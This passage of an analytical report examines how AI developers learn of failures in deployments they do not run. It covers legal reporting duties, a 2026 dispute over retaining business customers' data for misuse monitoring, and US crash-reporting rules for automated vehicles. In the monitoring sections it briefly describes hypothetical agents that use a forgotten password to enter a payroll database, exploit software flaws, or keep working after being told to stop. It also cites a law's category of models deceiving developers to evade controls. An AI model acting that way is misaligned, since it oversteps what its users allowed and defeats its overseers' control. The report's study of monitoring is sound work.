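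Connected installations may not send back much more. Poolside, which develops coding models, says in its documentation that it has no access to customers' data in an older type of installation that runs in their own cloud accounts. A contract can provide for telemetry, but this often consists of crash reports, response times and version numbers, which would not reveal the dropped allergies.

When a developer licenses a model for use in another firm's devices, that firm may decide that nobody should see the conversations. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on its Private Cloud Compute servers. In 2024, Apple described this server system as closed even to its own staff, with only approved types of logs and measurements leaving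 the servers.

On those terms, Google can't directly see what iPhone users ask or what the model answers. The announcement didn't mention any arrangement for reporting failures to Google, though the private contract could contain one. Even with reports, failures would be hard to diagnose because Apple adapts the model and writes the software around it. A bad answer from Siri might come from Gemini, from Apple's changes or from the way the two work together. If Google's own copy of Gemini answered the same question well, Google still wouldn't know which of Apple's changes was responsible.

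Developers of open weights have no contract with most of the people who run their models. They rely mostly on people volunteering information. Meta, for example, has a web form for reporting bad outputs from its Llama models. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence of anyone tracking and sharing how people use open models. They suggest surveying users and putting identifiers in models' outputs. These methods could show that a model is popular with law firms, for instance, but not how often it invents precedents.

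Pratt and Tanjaya also write that developers of both closed and open models may lack data from deployments, while the application makers who have it may be unable to share it because of privacy restrictions and worries about competitors. Developers' ignorance is therefore partly a result of other companies' commitments to their customers, and a developer can't fix that by building a better monitor.

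### Laws that require others to report back

Legal duties could give a developer some of the information it lacks when someone else runs its model. Stein and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a law that already requires companies to report what happens after a system goes on sale. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. The "provider", the company that puts such a system on the market, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The "deployer", which uses the system in its work, must monitor it and inform the provider where relevant, immediately if there is a serious incident. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days common on AI platforms.

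These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Even then, the information may not reach the company that built the model. Suppose a software firm uses GPT-6 Astra to build a product that ranks job applicants, and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system. If the supermarket discovers that the product marks down applicants with foreign degrees, it has to tell the software firm. OpenAI has to give certain technical information to firms that build on its models, but the Act places no general duty on those firms to report ordinary faults to OpenAI.

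Another part of the Act applies directly to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, together with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The duty also covers open-weight models that are powerful enough.

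The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet this duty, allows for deployments that they can't see. It suggests looking for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and making it easy for users and companies building on the model to report them. This approach fits the possibility that outsiders find most of the failures that matter. It also gives developers with no access to their model's logs a practical way to look for serious incidents.

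Most failures do not count as "serious" under the Act, though. A serious incident involves a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A coding assistant's deletion of a customer's files would rarely qualify, nor would the small, repeated errors that a developer could take as a warning before someone is badly hurt.

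California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a narrower scope. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The "critical safety incidents" they must report include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that evades the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

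SB 53 doesn't require a hosting platform or licensee to tell the model's developer when something goes wrong, so a developer that licenses its model widely has to arrange in its contracts for failures to be reported back, or wait for someone to tell it. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so the state may learn of an incident before the developer does. By contrast, US regulators require some companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including companies that only operate the vehicles.

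## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' data for safety monitoring

In June 2026 Anthropic told business customers with zero data retention that the arrangement would not cover its most capable models. By December, some of those customers could use the models and store the data themselves. Between June and December, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide how much of their models' work for customers they needed to see. Anthropic also had to decide how many sales it would risk for that access.

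### From Anthropic's storage to the customer's

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. The rule changed nothing for Anthropic's direct customers who did not have zero data retention.

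Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests or accounts. If a criminal steals a bank's access key, each request may look like ordinary bank business, so software that checks one request and then discards it will probably miss the theft. Comparing a month of requests might reveal that whoever holds the key has started asking about very different things at odd hours. OpenAI describes the same weakness in its own request-by-request checks, so the two companies disagreed only about how to fix it.

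The rule was a bigger change on Amazon Bedrock, which normally keeps AI developers from seeing customers' conversations. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that customers could use the two models only if they turned on a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for storage and possible human review.

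That arrangement lasted three days in its original form. On 12 June AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US government export-control directive unrelated to data retention. The models later became available again, and by July Anthropic stated on its help page that retained data from Bedrock stayed in AWS and that from Google's platform stayed in Google's cloud. Anthropic may therefore have received very few Bedrock conversations under the June rule.

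The old setting still exists, though AWS now calls it "legacy". AWS says it doesn't currently share any content with developers, whatever the customer chooses. A bank that turned the setting on in June and left it on has permitted Anthropic to see its conversations, but Anthropic sees none of them. The replacement setting, "aws_review", permits only AWS's own review.

### What customers objected to

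Many companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept AI developers from accessing their data, and their lawyers and security teams had approved it on that basis. They now had to add Anthropic to the list of companies that handle their data, amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, wrote that without its neutral position "AWS Bedrock is first-party Anthropic, with fewer features."

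Healthcare organisations in the United States need a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patients' data for them. Many had one with AWS that covered Bedrock, but none with Anthropic that covered this new route. A hospital that turned on the setting might have broken the law even if nobody at Anthropic opened a file.

European customers worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. AWS is an American company too, which weakens this objection as an argument against Anthropic in particular. Earlier Claude models on Bedrock had protected these customers because they left no stored conversations for anyone to demand. The July change moved the data from one American company to another, so it did little to protect them.

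The short notice caused the sharpest complaints. The sharing setting became available at the same time as the models, without any warning to security teams. AWS provided a way to block the setting across an organisation, but described it in an unannounced subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company watching the usual log could have missed an employee turning it on.

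Some developers doubted the 30-day limit. One commenter in a Hacker News thread called *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that a coding assistant reads so many files that "all traffic" can amount to a company's entire codebase. Anthropic had also promised in June not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, but that promise did not address how long the data would be kept.

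*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. The retention rule was meant to show Anthropic more of what its model did, but the foundation's refusal is a small example of how retention can reduce what a developer learns, since outside testers also find failures.

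### The two alternatives

OpenAI responded first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the move as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

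Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had developed the programme with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, so the work must have started well before OpenAI's preview. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that these customers mostly accepted the case for monitoring. They objected to outsiders doing the review, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already had the training and clearance.

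Anthropic's design works roughly as follows when a customer uses all of its options:

1. The customer sends a request and Claude answers. Classifiers check the request on its own, as they did before.
2. The prompt and answer go to cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of the stored traffic and look for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen access key.
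4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through an API.
5. The team opens its own records and decides whether the alert is a real attack, an AI agent doing something it shouldn't, or a false alarm.

OpenAI's system works similarly up to the alert. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who appeals can choose to send more.

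The table compares both designs with the 30-day rule as it applies to Anthropic's direct customers.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic | In the customer's own cloud storage | On the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer manages its own | The customer | The customer |
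| What software reads it | Anthropic's monitoring systems | Monitoring systems that Anthropic runs, or that AWS or Google runs on the platforms they manage | OpenAI's monitoring systems |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who may look at the content | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, if software flags it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

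In both of the newer designs, software has to decrypt conversations to scan them. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that a promise that employees can't see the data is different from a promise that the company's systems can't, and that neither company had explained how its software would read the data.

One possible method is confidential computing, in which a program runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. The customer's system first requests signed proof from the processor of which program is running, a step called remote attestation, and releases the key only if the proof matches a program the customer trusts. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who heads an OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, discusses these techniques for safety checks and lists software updates among the difficulties. A developer that learns of a new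 kind of misuse will want to change its monitor quickly, but each change produces a program the customer hasn't yet approved.

### Where both systems stood in December

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's API, the Anthropic-run service that AWS sells, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available. Customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, and Anthropic charges nothing.

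The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. It covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, as well as the earlier Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications while the new programme is rolling out. On Bedrock, that exemption ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days, although it plans to let them hold the keys and supply the storage.

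OpenAI's position is less clear. It had planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but there was little public sign of either by early December, though it may have given customers details privately. AWS's November terms for OpenAI's models on Bedrock describe a different arrangement, in which AWS keeps only traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can request full zero retention.

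### What the developer learns from an alert

Both companies designed their monitoring mainly to catch people misusing the model. A customer alerted to a stolen key learns something valuable about its own security, but the developer doesn't necessarily learn anything about its model, which may have worked as intended while an unauthorized person used it.

Some alerts concern the model's own failures. Anthropic's monitoring also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop. A developer would want to know about these cases, so it matters who receives the alert.

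Suppose a bank asks an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts, and the agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to open a payroll database. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's software flags the conversation, and an approved reviewer can read it, see that nobody asked for the payroll data, and describe the problem to the people who train the model. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank's security team gets the alert and has the full conversation in the bank's own storage. The bank can change the password and restrict the agent the same afternoon, but Anthropic may learn of the problem only if the bank reports it.

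With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn that something like "unauthorised access, high severity" had happened at that customer. It could count such signals and notice an increase after releasing a new version of the model. But unless its categories distinguish a runaway agent from a human intruder, it wouldn't know whether the model caused the incident.

False alarms make alert counts harder to use. Suppose a monitor checks one million sessions, and in 100 of them an agent exceeded its instructions. The monitor catches 80 of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other sessions, so it produces about 1,080 alerts, of which only 7% are real. If a new version of the model doubles the number of real cases to 200, the monitor catches 160 and total alerts rise to about 1,160. The failure has become twice as common, but the developer sees only 7% more alerts and could easily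 attribute the increase to a busy month.

The customers' staff would know better because they can open each case and rule out false alarms. If they marked every alert "real" or "false" and sent back the verdict, the developer would see confirmed cases rise from 80 to 160 without reading any prompts. OpenAI lets customers decide whether to share information about an alert, and according to Anthropic's announcement, the flags go to the customer, whose people "take it from there". Requiring customers to return a verdict would be a fairly small addition to either contract and would probably be more useful to the developer than a larger number of unexplained signals.

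Splitting the alerts among customers also makes a widespread fault harder to recognise. If the same fault makes an agent delete access records once at each of 40 companies, each security team sees one strange event and may treat it as a fluke. If each company independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 98% chance that the developer hears from at least one of them, but on average it hears of only four cases and may think the fault is ten times rarer than it is. If the chance of a report is only 1%, the developer has about a one in three chance of hearing about the fault. OpenAI's category signals could reveal such a cluster if the monitor recognised the deletions as a risk.

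In this situation, Anthropic still has its classifiers' results for single requests, and it can learn from customers who remain under the 30-day rule. But it wanted the data to detect patterns that appear only across many requests, and those patterns go to the customer. Pogorelec also reports that the stored conversations are not available for training models or classifiers. If the monitor keeps missing a certain kind of failure at a bank, Anthropic will have to find out some other way.

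All three arrangements, like the older terms for abuse monitoring, would rarely reveal an ordinary mistake such as a wrong dose. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have a copy of the conversation, but by default its staff may not open it.

### What Anthropic was willing to risk

In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic expected its decision to keep business customers' data to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Five days after the report came out, OpenAI announced that it would not follow. A company that accepts such a risk presumably believes that the data is useful, and this is better evidence than a general statement that monitoring matters.

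The dispute was about data, and it fits the view that a developer's rights to data matter more for learning about its models than whether it operates them. Anthropic already ran the servers for its direct customers with zero data retention, but this had not given it the data it wanted. On Bedrock, it first asked for the data without asking to run the service, then accepted that AWS would store and review it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic can run both the model and the monitoring for a direct customer without any of its employees being allowed to read flagged conversations.

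It also fits a reading in which Anthropic mostly wanted to stop attacks and cared less about studying its model. A bank warned about a stolen key can cancel the key whether or not Anthropic hears about it, so handing the alerts to customers gave up little if protection was the main aim. If learning was an important aim, Anthropic gave up a good deal within three months, perhaps because it was losing sales. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI was satisfied with keeping the alert and leaving the case to the customer. A week later, Anthropic offered its largest customers a system that left both the alert and the case with them.

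The available evidence does not include a count of what retention uncovered. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says that Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised customer accounts against the customers themselves, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Those cases show that the method can work. But Anthropic's report covered February to July, and the 30-day rule existed for only about the last seven weeks of that period. The models were also unavailable for part of those weeks. Anthropic may have found some or all of the attacks in data it was already keeping.

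Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the fullest public set of cases, describes malicious cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including one against roughly 50 organisations that extended over several sessions. The cases support Anthropic's claim that serious misuse can spread over many requests. But none of them can count as a discovery made under the new 30-day rule, because all the operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the Claude models that the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

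The lack of cases on Fable and Mythos is hard to interpret. Their safeguards may have blocked attackers early, attackers may have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or the monitoring may have missed cases. The models had also been on sale for less than three months.

Anthropic also hasn't publicly explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the company argued only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time", and that it hasn't disclosed how much history the new monitoring uses. Anthropic could rerun the monitor on cases it has already confirmed, using one day, one week and one month of each customer's history. If a week of data were enough to catch 95% of those cases, the remaining three weeks would be hard to justify to a hospital. Evidence that a week caught only 40%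 might have made customers more willing to accept the original rule.

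## What official crash reports show

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. These companies differ greatly in how much they can observe of their vehicles in use. Some run their own robotaxis. Others sell cars to private owners, and only some of those cars send crash data back to the maker.

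### Which crashes companies must report

The rule, known as the Standing General Order, applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106 of them, including carmakers, parts suppliers, developers of automated driving systems and firms that operate vehicles with those systems. The order covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves.

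The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious automated-driving crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

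Earlier versions of the order were stricter. They gave companies one day to report the worst crashes, covered Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow, and required each company with a duty to report a crash to file separately. One report per crash is now usually enough. The amended order runs for three years, but NHTSA also needs government approval for the paperwork the order requires. NHTSA sought to renew that approval for another three years, without changing the order, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

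The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day a company receives "notice" of it. Notice can be almost anything, including a news story, a lawsuit or an unverified complaint, but a company can't report a crash it never hears about. The number of reports therefore depends on both how often the cars crash and how often the companies find out.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a significant weakness in NHTSA's reporting order. A carmaker can collect data on how its system performs but choose not to collect data on crashes, and it then owes NHTSA no report until somebody tells it about a crash. Ford, for instance, learned of one fatal crash from social media. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reports from any carmaker with the technical means to learn of crashes. NHTSA did not make this change, so the order still gives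 carmakers a reason not to collect crash data.

### Three ways of hearing about a crash

| | Who operates the car | What the developer receives automatically | Other common sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet run by its developer | The developer | Detailed sensor data | The developer's own staff |
| Private car with crash telematics, such as a Tesla | The owner | Alerts, mostly from crashes that fire airbags or similar devices | Complaints and claims |
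| Private car without crash telematics | The owner | Nothing about the crash | Complaints and claims |

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on Level 2 systems contained the first official figures for private cars. Twelve companies had reported 392 crashes by 15 May 2022, and they most often learned of them through telematics and customers' complaints or claims. Teslas accounted for 273 of the crashes, or 70%, according to Automotive Fleet.

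NHTSA warned that a maker with advanced telemetry might report more crashes than others simply because it heard about more. A maker without such telemetry might learn of a crash late or never. Even an owner who files a claim may not mention that the assistance system was on, leaving the maker unaware that it has to report the crash. NHTSA repeats these warnings alongside its 2026 data.

Finding the crashes that the order covers takes carmakers a lot of work. Under an older rule, they sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, according to a comment from the industry's trade association (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). Many of the cars involved had no Level 2 system, but companies still have to check reports like these, often repeatedly.

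Companies reported the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 Level 2 crashes. NHTSA explains that a maker may quickly learn through telematics that an airbag fired but not whether anyone was injured. The maker has then discovered the crash but may know too little to diagnose it or judge how serious it was.

Companies with automated driving systems knew more about their crashes. NHTSA's companion *Summary Report* (2022) on those systems covers 130 crashes from 25 companies and lists 108 as causing no injuries. The companies learned of crashes mainly through telematics, reports from employees in the field and messages from test operations. Companies still have to name their source in each report, so readers can compare sources for individual carmakers in the files that accompany NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the agency updates monthly.

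Robotaxi companies also hear about very minor crashes. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 automated-driving crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system on. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was the one in front 97% of the time.

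To learn about these bumps, the companies seem to rely more on sensors, remote staff or passengers than on an employee at the wheel. By the first half of 2025, 89% of crashes involving automated cars and other light vehicles happened with no safety driver on board, up from 5% in 2021, and the companies were still reporting them. The share of crashes they know about is unknown, because nobody has counted the bumps that their sensors missed. NHTSA expects automated-driving companies to "normally monitor all crashes", but that is an assumption in a paperwork estimate.

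Outsiders would have found far fewer of these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) graded automated-driving incidents by whether a reasonable person would report them to the police. Police were involved in only about half of those that clearly qualified. Abraham and colleagues compared California's mandatory collision reports with the media-based AI Incident Database. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). This counts against the idea that outsiders find most failures regardless of who runs the system, at least for minor collisions, though journalists presumably do much better at finding fatal ones.

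### What Tesla's telemetry missed

Tesla is an especially useful case because it receives data from cars that other people operate. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was in use. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. For the other 510, which companies reported under the order, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

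The detailed records were very helpful for diagnosis. In 55 of the 446 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, for example by turning the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. An owner who believed the car was still steering couldn't have explained this in a complaint. Across all 956 crashes, investigators attributed 165 to another vehicle and set aside 81 that were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it wasn't fully engaged. They couldn't classify another 131.

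Tesla didn't know about every crash involving Autopilot, and some that it missed were severe. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on for which Tesla had received no telematic alert. A car sends this alert over the mobile network, so Tesla doesn't receive it if there is no signal or the crash breaks the antenna. Tesla also received data mostly from crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, meaning an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a mechanism in the bonnet that protects pedestrians.

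In NHTSA's national data for 2021, 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment. Suppose cars with Autopilot on had 1,000 police-reported crashes, and airbags deployed in the same 18%. Tesla would get alerts for about 180 of them, or 162 if one in ten alerts failed to arrive. If owners, police or journalists told Tesla about 10% of the remaining 838 crashes, it would learn of another 84. Tesla would then know about 246 of the 1,000 crashes.

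This calculation assumes that crashes with Autopilot on resemble crashes in general, which they probably don't. People are likely to use Autopilot more on fast roads, where impacts are harder. NHTSA also describes high-energy crashes in which neither the system nor an inattentive driver reacted properly. If airbags fired in 40% of Autopilot crashes, Tesla would get about 400 alerts before accounting for any failures. Seat-belt tensioners may also fire in crashes where airbags don't, which would raise the number. But airbags sometimes fire only in the other vehicle, and many minor crashes never reach the police, so the share of all collisions that Tesla is alerted to could be lower than a quarter.

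Tesla probably knows about a much larger share of the crashes the order covers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says airbag deployment is the condition reported crashes most often meet, and airbag deployment also triggers Tesla's alerts. But this reasoning could be partly circular, since airbag crashes may dominate the reports because they are the ones makers hear about.

Most of the other Level 2 makers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. Their cars were privately owned, as Teslas were, so Tesla's better information came from its access to data and not from operating the cars. This fits the view that data rights matter more than operation. But NHTSA concluded that Tesla's telematics could not fully explain why its crash reports differed from other makers'. The agency had also found a pattern of frontal crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, and this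 finding led to a recall.

An airbag trigger, like the AI companies' misuse classifiers, detects only the kinds of events that somebody anticipated, so it can miss a car drifting into a barrier at low speed. Police reports provide a rough check on how much the trigger misses, but AI services have nothing similar.

### Why counts of reports are hard to compare

The number of reports a company files is the product of three quantities:

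reports = miles driven with the system on × reportable crashes per mile × share of crashes the company knows about

Suppose one carmaker files 800 crash reports and another files 200. Both may have had 1,000 crashes, with the first learning of 80% of them and the second 20%. Or both may learn of the same share of their crashes, but the first company's customers drive four times as far, or its system crashes four times as often per mile.

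Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026 the agency declined to add a mileage requirement because, it said, the order is meant to give early warning and not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring incidents and comparing systems. Mileage would settle only one of the three quantities, so a carmaker with few reports per mile might still have either a safe system or poor telemetry.

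Telling those two explanations apart requires a crash count that doesn't depend on the carmaker, which police records can't yet provide. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) found that Texas police recorded automation in only 0.23% of vehicles that crashed between March 2023 and July 2024, and specified Level 2 in only 11% of those entries. Yet more than a quarter of model-year 2021 vehicles had Level 2 features, according to the Alliance's figures.

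Different reporting thresholds complicate the comparison between robotaxis and private cars. NHTSA expects about 5,425 automated-driving reports and 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, but only the automated-driving companies have to report minor property damage. For the more serious crashes that companies must report within five days, it expects 2,810 automated-driving reports and 3,704 Level 2 reports.

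Even these numbers look surprisingly close, given how small robotaxi fleets are. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, US buyers bought about 15.7 million new vehicles from model year 2025, and about half of new vehicles offered Level 2 steering assistance. Carmakers may be missing many Level 2 crashes, but other factors could also explain the small gap. Robotaxis spend much of the day driving in cities with the system on, while private cars are usually parked. Tow-aways count only for automated driving systems. NHTSA's automated-driving figure is also a forecast that assumes a lot of growth, since Wiacek found only 1,493 crashes over four years.

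A company can also have a record of a crash and leave it out of its own statistics. Two senators pointed out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla's safety figures count a crash against its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. If a driver sees danger and takes control ten seconds before a crash, the order's 30-second window includes the crash but Tesla's figures don't. The Alliance wants NHTSA to adopt a five-second window too, in line with international rules.

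The order leaves out near misses, where access to data may help developers most. It doesn't require a report when a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. The senators' letter cites a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla employees described watching videos of cars nearly hitting children. Tesla could learn from those videos, while a carmaker that depends on insurance claims would probably never hear about the same events. NHTSA chose not to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, so its data can't show how large this advantage is.

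### Suppliers and hired operators

Private car owners are a poor comparison for companies that license AI models. A bank with a licensed chatbot has engineers, keeps records and can agree in its contract to report faults, whereas most drivers would not know whom to call. This should make licensees more useful sources of information about failures. But a crash leaves visible damage and often leads to an insurance claim, while the bank's customers may never notice a chatbot's bad advice.

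Companies that supply parts and software to carmakers are more like AI licensors. NHTSA's order names Mobileye, Bosch, Aptiv and Nvidia as well as the carmakers, and each must report any crash it learns of involving a car with its Level 2 equipment or software. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) objected that suppliers would have to monitor far more vehicles than any single carmaker would. It explained that carmakers usually assemble a Level 2 system from several companies' parts, so if a car had one supplier's camera, another's radar and a third's processors, a single crash could lead to four reports.

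This objection concerns how much suppliers might have to do and leaves open how much they learn about crashes. The companies that reported the most Level 2 crashes in the 2022 summary were the carmakers Tesla, Honda and Subaru. If suppliers had heard about most crashes, one might expect a company that sells to several carmakers to be near the top. Their absence from the top three is only weak evidence that suppliers were unaware of crashes, because most of the crashes involved Teslas, and Tesla develops Autopilot itself.

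Information seems to pass between companies more easily in automated driving. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that when a developer hires another firm to operate its test vehicles, both are likely to learn of a crash. A developer and a carmaker may also both learn of one through their commercial relationship. In the 2022 data, the three companies that reported the most automated-driving crashes were the developers Waymo and Cruise and the transport operator Transdev.

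A developer can therefore learn about crashes involving vehicles another company operates. But test fleets are a favourable case, because a developer puts test vehicles on the road largely to learn from them. A bank licenses a chatbot to serve its customers, and anything the developer learns from it is at most a side effect.

The 2025 amendment made this question harder to study. Previously, every company involved in a crash had to report it, so a missing report from the developer could mean that it hadn't heard about the crash. Now a single report usually satisfies the order, because NHTSA found that duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion.

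The older reports are still public, however. They identify both the company that filed the report and the company that operated the vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). Since 2023 they have also included a field for other companies that should report the same crash. A researcher could select crashes in which the operator wasn't the developer and check how often the developer filed its own report. The public files give only the month of each crash and report, so they would rarely show how many days later the developer found out. They also wouldn't show whether a developer that failed to report a crash knew about it.

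A clearer test would be possible if a robotaxi developer such as Waymo licensed its driving system to a carmaker for private cars. The same software would then run both in a fleet the developer operates and in cars it doesn't, under the same reporting thresholds.

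## What investigations of single accidents and breaches found

Investigators can sometimes work out how a company learned of a failure, because they obtain logs, letters and internal messages and establish who knew what on which day. Crash statistics rarely show this. Four cases are especially useful. Ford had sold its cars to private owners, while Waymo, Cruise and Microsoft each ran the system that failed. Ford heard about its crashes late because its cars didn't send the right data. The other three companies had far better records, yet Microsoft missed an intrusion, Waymo took weeks to understand a fault, and Cruise understood what had happened within hours but didn't tell regulators.

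| | Who ran the system | What the developer could see | Who raised the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024 | Private owners | Partial driving data | A driver on a web forum; crash investigators | 13 days; 32 days |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Waymo | Recordings from its own cars | Waymo's monitoring, journalists and a school district, in a disputed order | Weeks to find the cause |
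| Cruise pedestrian crash, 2023 | Cruise | Recordings from its own car | Cruise | Hours |
| Exchange Online intrusion, 2023 | Microsoft | Logs from its own servers | A customer | About a month |

### Ford's two fatal crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the other driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second car, killing two people. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced how Ford learned of both crashes.

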